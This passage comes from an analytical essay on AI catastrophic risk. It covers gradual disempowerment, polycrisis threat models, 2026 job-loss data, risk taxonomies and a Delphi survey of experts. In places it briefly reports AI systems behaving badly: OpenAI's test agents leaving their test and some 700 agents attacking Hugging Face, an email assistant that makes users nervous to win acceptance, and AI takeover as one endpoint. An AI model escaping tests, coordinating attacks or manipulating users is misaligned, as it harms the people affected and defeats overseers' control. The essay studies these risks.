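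Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2035. Fabricated videos have made it nearly impossible to tell what is real, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers use household devices to attack infrastructure. Complex financial products have made markets less stable. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthy society might recover, but this one has already lost much of the trust and stability it would need to do so.

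Gradual disempowerment is also slow, and Chin puts both ideas under the heading "gradual loss of control". But they predict different things.

| Account | How the harm develops | Is a final shock necessary? | Condition of institutions beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive catastrophe | A highly advanced AI system acts suddenly | The system's action is the shock | Possibly healthy |
| Accumulative catastrophe | Many smaller harms weaken society | Yes | Fragile |
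| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions need people less and less | No | Possibly rich and efficient |

Signs of an accumulative catastrophe would include failing services, unstable markets and falling trust. Gradual disempowerment might never produce these signs. Crime could fall and the economy could boom while voters' choices mattered less each year.

### A polycrisis

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how AI might cause a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. A threat model is a systematic study of particular ways something could go badly wrong. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compares it to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, which covers any failure plausible enough to prepare for and does not try to show that one will happen.

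Bales claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will together do much more damage than they would separately, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. The argument assumes that no single government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has an insatiable goal. It therefore does not rely on the sudden arrival of a hostile superintelligence.

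The argument depends mostly on the second claim, and Bales gives four reasons for it, each describing how one harm acts as a risk factor for the others. Unemployment and inequality can produce unrest that weakens the state. Responding to one emergency uses up staff and money needed for the next, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so. And false information makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

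Several harms together can raise the risk of catastrophe by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that shocks twice as large are a quarter as likely, and that three separate harms each reduce by 20% the size of shock a society can survive. One harm alone raises the chance of a fatal shock by about 56%, since 1 ÷ 0.8² is about 1.56. Three increases of that size add up to 169%. But the three harms together cut the survivable size to 0.8³, or about 51% of the original, which raises the chance by about 281%. The increase would be smaller if the harms overlapped or if one of them prompted people to prepare for the others.

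Bales calls the model complementary to Kasirzadeh's. Its three possible endings are the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, extreme concentration of power, and a takeover by AI systems. Bales also gives a reason to expect bad results even from AI that does what people ask. Companies and governments may tell it to maximise what they can measure, such as economic output, rather than protect things they care about but can't measure as easily, such as well-being.

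The accounts differ over work and the state. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on a lasting fall in the economic importance of human labour, whereas Bales leaves open whether new jobs will eventually replace the old ones, because even temporary unemployment could cause unrest. Bales also expects the crises to weaken many states at first, while Kulveit and colleagues describe states that AI makes stronger. A state could go through both if disorder helped an authoritarian leader take over and that leader then used AI to rebuild it.

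Bales also blurs Kasirzadeh's distinction by arguing that many small harms could lead to a decisive event, because a society already facing several crises would be easier for an AI system to overpower.

The model deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as stronger cyber defences, and interactions that reduce harm, such as an accident that leads to better regulation. These omissions are reasonable in a search for possible failures, but they mean the paper supports further study of a polycrisis without showing how likely one is.

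### Missing jobs in 2026

The first step of the disempowerment argument, that AI replaces human work, is the easiest to check. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, they found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

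The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. A shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4.5% of the expected total. It would be fully explained if white-collar employment had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019 for reasons other than AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Interest rates had risen steeply in the year before April 2023, and ChatGPT had been available for only five months by then.

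Entry-level hiring gives a somewhat stronger hint. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed across the economy. Even this comparison is imperfect, because technology companies, which use a lot of AI, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies publicly attributed to AI since May 2023, with only about 1,200 in October 2026. The total averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The count misses jobs that employers leave unfilled. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales.

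AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Many of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and they are of little use to a graduate looking for a first office job.

No wave of AI layoffs arrived in 2026, and Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). Irwin and Brown likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. A steady unemployment rate would not rule out the Burning Glass Institute's finding. The US labour force has about 170 million people, so 1.5 million more unemployed would raise the rate by only about 0.9 percentage points. Many of the people offices did not hire have probably taken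 other jobs or stayed in education, so they would not count as unemployed.

Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have usually waited for downturns to make layoffs from automation (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). If AI follows that pattern, the lack of mass layoffs in a growing economy is weak evidence that jobs are safe, and the next recession may be a better test.

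Even Goldman's projection falls far short of the disempowerment the argument describes, because companies and governments would still depend heavily on people. If one in 11 workers never earned anything again, and they had earned average wages, labour's share of output would fall from 60% to about 55%. The figures for 2026 therefore fit an early stage of disempowerment, but they also fit a temporary slump in office hiring like earlier ones.

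None of these figures measures political influence. Losing work might even make people more politically active at first. Bales cites research in which educated people who cannot get the positions they expected turn against the existing elite.

### Whether voters could share out the income

If AI makes a country richer, voters could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. People do not need a job to vote, so they can keep political influence after they stop working. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work and receive large public payments, yet politicians court them because so many of them vote.

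Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem to the state. People would depend on the state for income, but it would no longer need them for revenue and could threaten to cut payments to groups that opposed it. Pensioners are only a partial counterexample, because they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to draw pensions themselves.

The form of redistribution affects how much influence citizens keep. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies would have a legal claim that is harder to withdraw than a monthly payment, although they would still need courts willing to enforce it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, prefers to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Workers in these jobs could still disrupt services by striking, which would give them some influence that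 a cash payment would not.

The objection is therefore strongest if voters act early, while most of them still have both jobs and votes that count. Kulveit and colleagues support progressive taxes on AI revenue but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. A country that limits or taxes AI heavily may fall behind one that does not, so they think success will depend on international coordination.

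### AI that represents ordinary people

Another hope is that AI could strengthen the people it might otherwise displace. A loyal assistant could read a 900-page bill, explain how it affects its user and help thousands of people with the same interest to organise. Now, mainly companies and rich people can pay lobbyists to do this. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their proposals.

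Proponents of the disempowerment argument say that loyal AI would not be enough to preserve human influence. An AI system that faithfully serves a company may advise it to replace its staff. If a thousand companies take the same advice, their customers lose income and all the companies may suffer, even though every system did what its owner wanted. The incentives cause this problem, so making each system more obedient does not fix it.

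A delegate also cannot give its user bargaining power the user doesn't have. It might find a tenant the best available lease, but the tenant would still need money for the rent. Delegates would help most where people have power but don't use it, for example because they don't vote or don't know that others share their complaint. They would help less once people had nothing that a company or government needed.

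### How fast organisations change

The argument may also overestimate how quickly AI will replace people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which also brought great change without acting as independent forces.

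AI adoption has been uneven so far. About 25% of US companies use AI, but in computing and publishing more than 60% do, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's figures. A company that has bought a chatbot may have changed little about how it operates.

This is a good objection to anyone who expects human labour to lose its importance within a few years. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only gradual change in what AI can do. They argue that competition will eventually overcome the obstacles, because organisations that keep people in charge of every decision will lose to those that don't. That seems likely in software or securities trading, where customers can switch quickly. It is less likely in courts, schools and hospitals, where competition is weaker and laws often require a qualified person.

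Speed still matters because it determines how many chances people have to respond. If labour's share of US output fell from 60% to 30% at one percentage point a year, voters would have seven or eight presidential elections in which to change course, compared with one or two at five points a year. But when the decline is slow, each year's loss may be too small to become an election issue.

Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they criticise people who want to keep existing arrangements for their own sake. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kulveit and colleagues want stronger institutions too, but they doubt that institutions will keep serving people once the institutions no longer depend on them.

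### What early evidence would look like

Each step in the chain from wages to political influence makes a prediction that researchers could check.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes human work less important | Labour's share of income falls most where companies use AI most | The share holds steady even after AI takes over most routine office work |
| Governments depend less on workers | Taxes on wages supply a shrinking share of revenue | New human jobs keep the wage tax base growing |
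| People lose political influence | Policy follows public opinion less closely where the first two changes have gone furthest | Voters in those places win lasting taxes or limits on AI |

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many major company decisions AI mostly makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how large a part it plays in writing laws. These figures would show whether people were handing over control even while employment stayed high. A fall in labour's share of income would not be enough by itself to show this, because by several measures the US share had already fallen by a few percentage points before language models existed.

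Rising wages would not refute the argument either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. This makes the argument harder to test, since both rising and falling wages are consistent with it. The share of tasks that still need a person would be more informative than wages.

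The third row of the table matters most and has the least data. Political scientists already compare what different groups of voters want with what governments do, so they could repeat the comparison in regions where AI has displaced many workers and in similar regions where it has not. They would need measurements from before the displacement, which they still have time to collect in most places.

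## How analysts classify and rank these pathways

Analysts sort AI risks into types because different risks, such as a home-made virus and a slow loss of voters' influence, require different preparations. The type usually suggests who should act. Classifying a danger as misuse draws attention to people who want to do harm, while classifying it as a malfunction draws attention to the engineers. Analysts disagree about what to sort by, and several of the ten cases change type from one scheme to the next.

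### Sorting by cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks by cause. Its categories are malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm; malfunctions, in which systems fail or escape human control; and systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. EU law uses "systemic risk" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so an attack with a virus developed with AI assistance would be a systemic risk under EU law but malicious use in the report.

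Bengio and colleagues examine two systemic risks in detail: AI's effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Trading crashes and nuclear escalation also fit their definition but don't have their own sections. Some of their assessments are out of date because they relied on evidence published before December 2025. They wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack and that AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. By the end of 2026, one hacker had left agents to attack more than 1,200 websites on their own, and internal models had found new attacks on encryption schemes.

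*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea behind the systemic category, under the name structural risk. Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before a harm and away from the conditions that made it likely. As an example, they cite some historians' argument that European railways contributed to the outbreak of the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, so neither label fits.

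A useful test for structural risk is whether the danger would remain if one person or company had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what started the slide. The flash crash of 2010 passes this test fairly well, because even without the large sale that day, the other trading programs would still have had similar limits, and another shock could have set them off.

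Circumstances such as commercial pressure also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make it look worse than its rivals. The death was an accident that commercial pressure helped cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post, treats structural risk as a category that overlaps with misuse and accidents. A report with a separate section for each category leaves out some of this overlap. The Uber crash would not count as systemic under Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires widespread use, because the car was part of a small test programme.

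*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar set of three causes but adds "risk amplifiers", such as competition and corporate indifference, which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Automated AI research fits better among these amplifiers than under any single cause. Grey and Segerie also expect most real cases to combine several causes.

### Sorting by responsibility

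In fault tree analysis, safety engineers start with a disaster and branch on one condition after another until the branches cover every possible cause. *TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, applies this method to AI. Its branches depend on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. Critch and Russell point out that completeness alone does little to make a classification useful, because sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every risk.

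| Type | Who is responsible | Example from *TASRA* |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who misjudged how far the effects would spread | A company generates hate speech to test a filter, and the text leaks |
| Worse than expected | Creators who meant to do good | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous |
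| Wilful indifference | Creators who put profit before known concerns | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its own users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals | Someone adapts a delivery drone to carry explosives |
| State weaponisation | Governments | An army uses drones for mass killing |

Harm of the first type can be very large. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, companies automate their managers and then the rest of their staff. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they can close deals faster. Eventually mines, builders, hauliers and robot factories supply one another without any human workers, and they use up farmland and drinking water. By then, people depend on the companies' products and cannot agree on when to shut the companies down. The story resembles the disempowerment argument but ends in physical ruin. It shows how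 nobody in particular might be to blame, but it is fiction and is not evidence that this outcome is likely.

Sorting pathways by responsibility makes it easier to see which rules could work. A law that holds developers liable may prevent harm that one developer could have foreseen. It is much less effective when the harm comes from interactions between many companies' systems, so Critch and Russell want institutions that can observe those interactions across the economy.

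### Sorting by legal duty

The EU's code of practice helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. According to Chin, the code names four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies that sign the code have to assess all four and look for others.

A short list of risks suits a code that company staff carry out. Developers can test a single model for signs of all four risks before releasing it, but they would learn much less from such a test about a crash caused by a thousand interacting trading programs.

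The code's criteria for selecting risks include how quickly the harm arrives and how hard it is to reverse. Gradual disempowerment would be slow but hard to reverse, so its place on the list would depend on how a company weighed the two criteria.

### The ten cases in three schemes

The table applies the three schemes to the ten cases. Many of the placements are open to argument.

| Case | Cause | Responsibility | Named risk in the EU code |
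|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Malicious use | Criminal or state weaponisation | CBRN weapons |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Malicious use | Criminal or state weaponisation | Cyber offence |
| Encryption discoveries | None until someone uses one | Unclear until someone uses one | Cyber offence, in part |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Malfunction | Bigger than expected | Loss of control, cyber offence |
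| Automated AI research | None of its own | Diffusion of responsibility | Loss of control, in part |
| Nuclear escalation | Systemic | State weaponisation or diffusion | None |
| Financial crashes | Systemic | Diffusion of responsibility | None |
| Mass persuasion | Malicious use | Criminal or state weaponisation | Harmful manipulation |
| Coups | Malicious use | State weaponisation | None |
| Gradual disempowerment | Systemic | Diffusion of responsibility | None |

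Four of the ten cases do not match any risk named in the EU code. In all four, the harm depends heavily on how governments, markets or armies use AI, which a developer can influence but not control.

The encryption discoveries fit badly into the cause and responsibility schemes, which apply only when somebody acts badly or something fails. The models worked as intended, and the companies reported the weaknesses. Nobody has used the discoveries, but the danger has already grown because someone may be storing encrypted data to read later. Chin's chain of hazard, event and consequence handles this case better, since a hazard can exist before any event.

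The Hugging Face incident looks like a malfunction, but that label leaves out the warnings OpenAI missed. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter suggests placing harm from negligence between accident and misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies in the same discussion that people can call something an accident and still hold someone responsible, as they do when they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes.

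*TASRA* has a similar gap. The incident partly fits its "bigger than expected" category, because OpenAI did not expect its agents to leave the test, but some staff had seen signs of trouble. "Wilful indifference" seems too strong, because different teams had seen different signs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists organisational failure as a separate starting point from misalignment, harmful human use and competition. The incident involved at least organisational failure and misalignment, so a scheme that allows only one label would leave out part of the explanation.

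Different observers may classify the same AI-enabled coup differently. If a plotter secretly programs the army's software to serve the plot, the plotter is misusing AI, but to the generals who rely on the software it has malfunctioned. If a government openly builds systems that obey only its leader, there may be no illegal act until the leader gives an illegal order. Competition between armies may also have pushed the government to automate, which is a structural cause. Each description suggests a different safeguard, and a country would probably need more than one.

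### Seven labels for one risk

Chin avoids the need for a single label by giving each risk seven. The table shows the labels for two of Chin's six risks.

| Dimension | What it describes | Cyber offence | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody means to cause harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI does something harmful well or fails at its task | Competent | Competent |
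| Entity | Whether people, AI or both cause the harm | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several interact | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether the steps follow in a line or feed back on each other | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | First-order |

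Chin connects the labels to safeguards. For intentional harm, Chin suggests that companies check who their customers are. The suggestions include studying the causes of failures for unintentional harm, and mapping how the agents interact for multi-agent harm.

A wrong label can therefore point to the wrong safeguard. Chin marks cyber offence as intentional and single-agent, but about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without a human attacker. Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because OpenAI was running its own models. A map of the agents' communications might have revealed the message board. Chin marks the entity as variable because AI could in theory carry out a cyberattack without any human involvement, but still marks the intent as intentional. Splitting cyber offence into two entries would solve the problem.

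The label for reach is harder to defend. Chin marks CBRN weapons and cyber offence as internalised, which should mean that the harm mostly stays with people directly involved, but most victims of an epidemic or a power cut would have had no part in causing it. Chin also labels gradual loss of control inconsistently, giving competency and order as variable in the discussion while using the labels shown above in the summary.

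The seven dimensions allow 192 combinations (3 × 2^6, because entity has three options and the others have two), but CBRN weapons and cyber offence differ only in the entity label. The labels describe how a harm comes about but give little indication of which step is hardest. No dimension covers what separated the two cases in practice, such as the laboratory skill a biological attack requires or the time engineers need to restore power.

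### A database of other people's lists

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine the many existing lists of AI risks. Their database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held 1,612 risks from 65 classifications in March 2025. Saeri and colleagues have since reported 1,725 risks from 74 classifications.

The lists were hard to merge because some sorted risks by broad causes and others by specific dangers. Slattery and colleagues therefore built two schemes. One records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the AI's deployment. The other sorts risks into seven subject areas with 24 subdivisions in total, from toxic content to competition between developers. People can combine the two, for example to search for unintentional harms within one subject.

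None of the classifications covered all 24 subdivisions, and the average one covered eight. A synthesis helps find such gaps, but the number of entries shows how often authors mention a risk, which is a poor guide to how large the risk is. Only about 1% of the entries concern competition between developers, compared with about 8% for toxic content, yet experts in a later study ranked competition among the most severe risks.

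Only 13% of the database's entries describe harm before deployment, while 62% describe harm after it and the rest don't specify. Several of the ten cases involve AI that had not yet been deployed. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, and internal models found the encryption weaknesses. A company using the database as a checklist would find many more entries about the products it sells than about the models it is still testing.

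### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri and colleagues used the same 24 subdivisions to rank the risks in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in which participants see each other's answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. In total, 272 experts from 37 countries took part between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The results appeared in June 2026.

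For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity in the first scenario.

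| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm without new measures (95% interval) | Chance with new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
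| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

Without new measures, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The order within the top five means little, because three risks tie and the other two are at most 0.05 points behind. Average severity also hides differences in the chance of catastrophe. False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities, but experts gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe, so they must have expected more harm from it at the middle severity levels.

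The second scenario is harder to interpret because Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert could imagine a different set. The figure for competition fell from 16.6% to 7%, perhaps because governments and companies that make serious efforts have already solved part of that problem. Larger falls may also reflect higher starting points.

### Averaged beliefs

The percentages are averages of what people believe, not counts of past events, since no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. Averages can hide disagreement. If 80 experts gave a risk a 2% chance and 20 gave it 60%, the average would be 13.6%, although four in five thought the risk far smaller. This may matter here because Saeri and colleagues found that participants differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

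The 95% intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Surveying 10,000 such experts would make the intervals very narrow without adding any evidence about AI.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance of catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from their data because the risks overlap. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). But if every other catastrophe happened only together with the most likely one, the combined chance would be 21.5%.

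They argue that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing guidelines for dams. Engineers can estimate a dam's risk from records of past failures and physical tests of the structure. The comparison is a fair reason to look for better evidence and take precautions, but a survey average is less reliable than an engineering estimate.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

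Participants had to compare risks as different as bioweapons and job losses, so they needed one scale for all of them. Saeri and colleagues adapted existing harm scales to cover ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Each kind has its own description at each level. The top level, for example, covers a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised that financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial with six experts, because some existing harms cost more than $10 billion each year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

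This makes the percentages hard to compare between risks. An expert might picture mass deaths when judging whether weapons could reach the catastrophic level, and lost income when judging unemployment. One participant wrote that even with new measures, it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that would come to $100 billion, so a steady cost with no single disaster could count as catastrophic. Nobody knows how many participants added up costs across years this way.

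### Who answered

The researchers recruited people through conferences, publications, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form for experts. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more likely to accept. About 79% of participants lived in North America or Europe, and only nine worked for a leading AI company.

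Participants also rated only the risks they knew well, so each risk had a different panel, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists may study a danger because it worries them, which could raise its ratings. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts' concerns may include things the severity scale does not capture.

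Agreement between the schemes and the survey is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Slattery and Saeri led both the repository and the Delphi study. Chin, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray co-authored the Delphi study, and Bucknall and Murray also led chapters of the *International AI Safety Report*. If they share a mistaken assumption, it could appear in all of these works.

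### Why forecasters gave lower figures

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century. The tournament's estimates for 2030, 0.01% to 0.35%, are also far below the Delphi study's figures.

The tournaments' much higher threshold could explain most of the gap. If a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely, raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million makes the chance 800 times smaller. The Delphi study's highest figure, 21.5%, would then fall to about 0.03%, which is within the tournaments' range. This rule is only an assumption, and many of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind may have involved no deaths.

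The choice of participants probably matters too. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a few years, but they may know less about the details of each danger. The 2022 tournament also took place before ChatGPT, so its participants had seen much less of what AI could do.

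Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That allows a tenfold difference, so estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent, even though a government might reasonably spend very different amounts on risks of those sizes.
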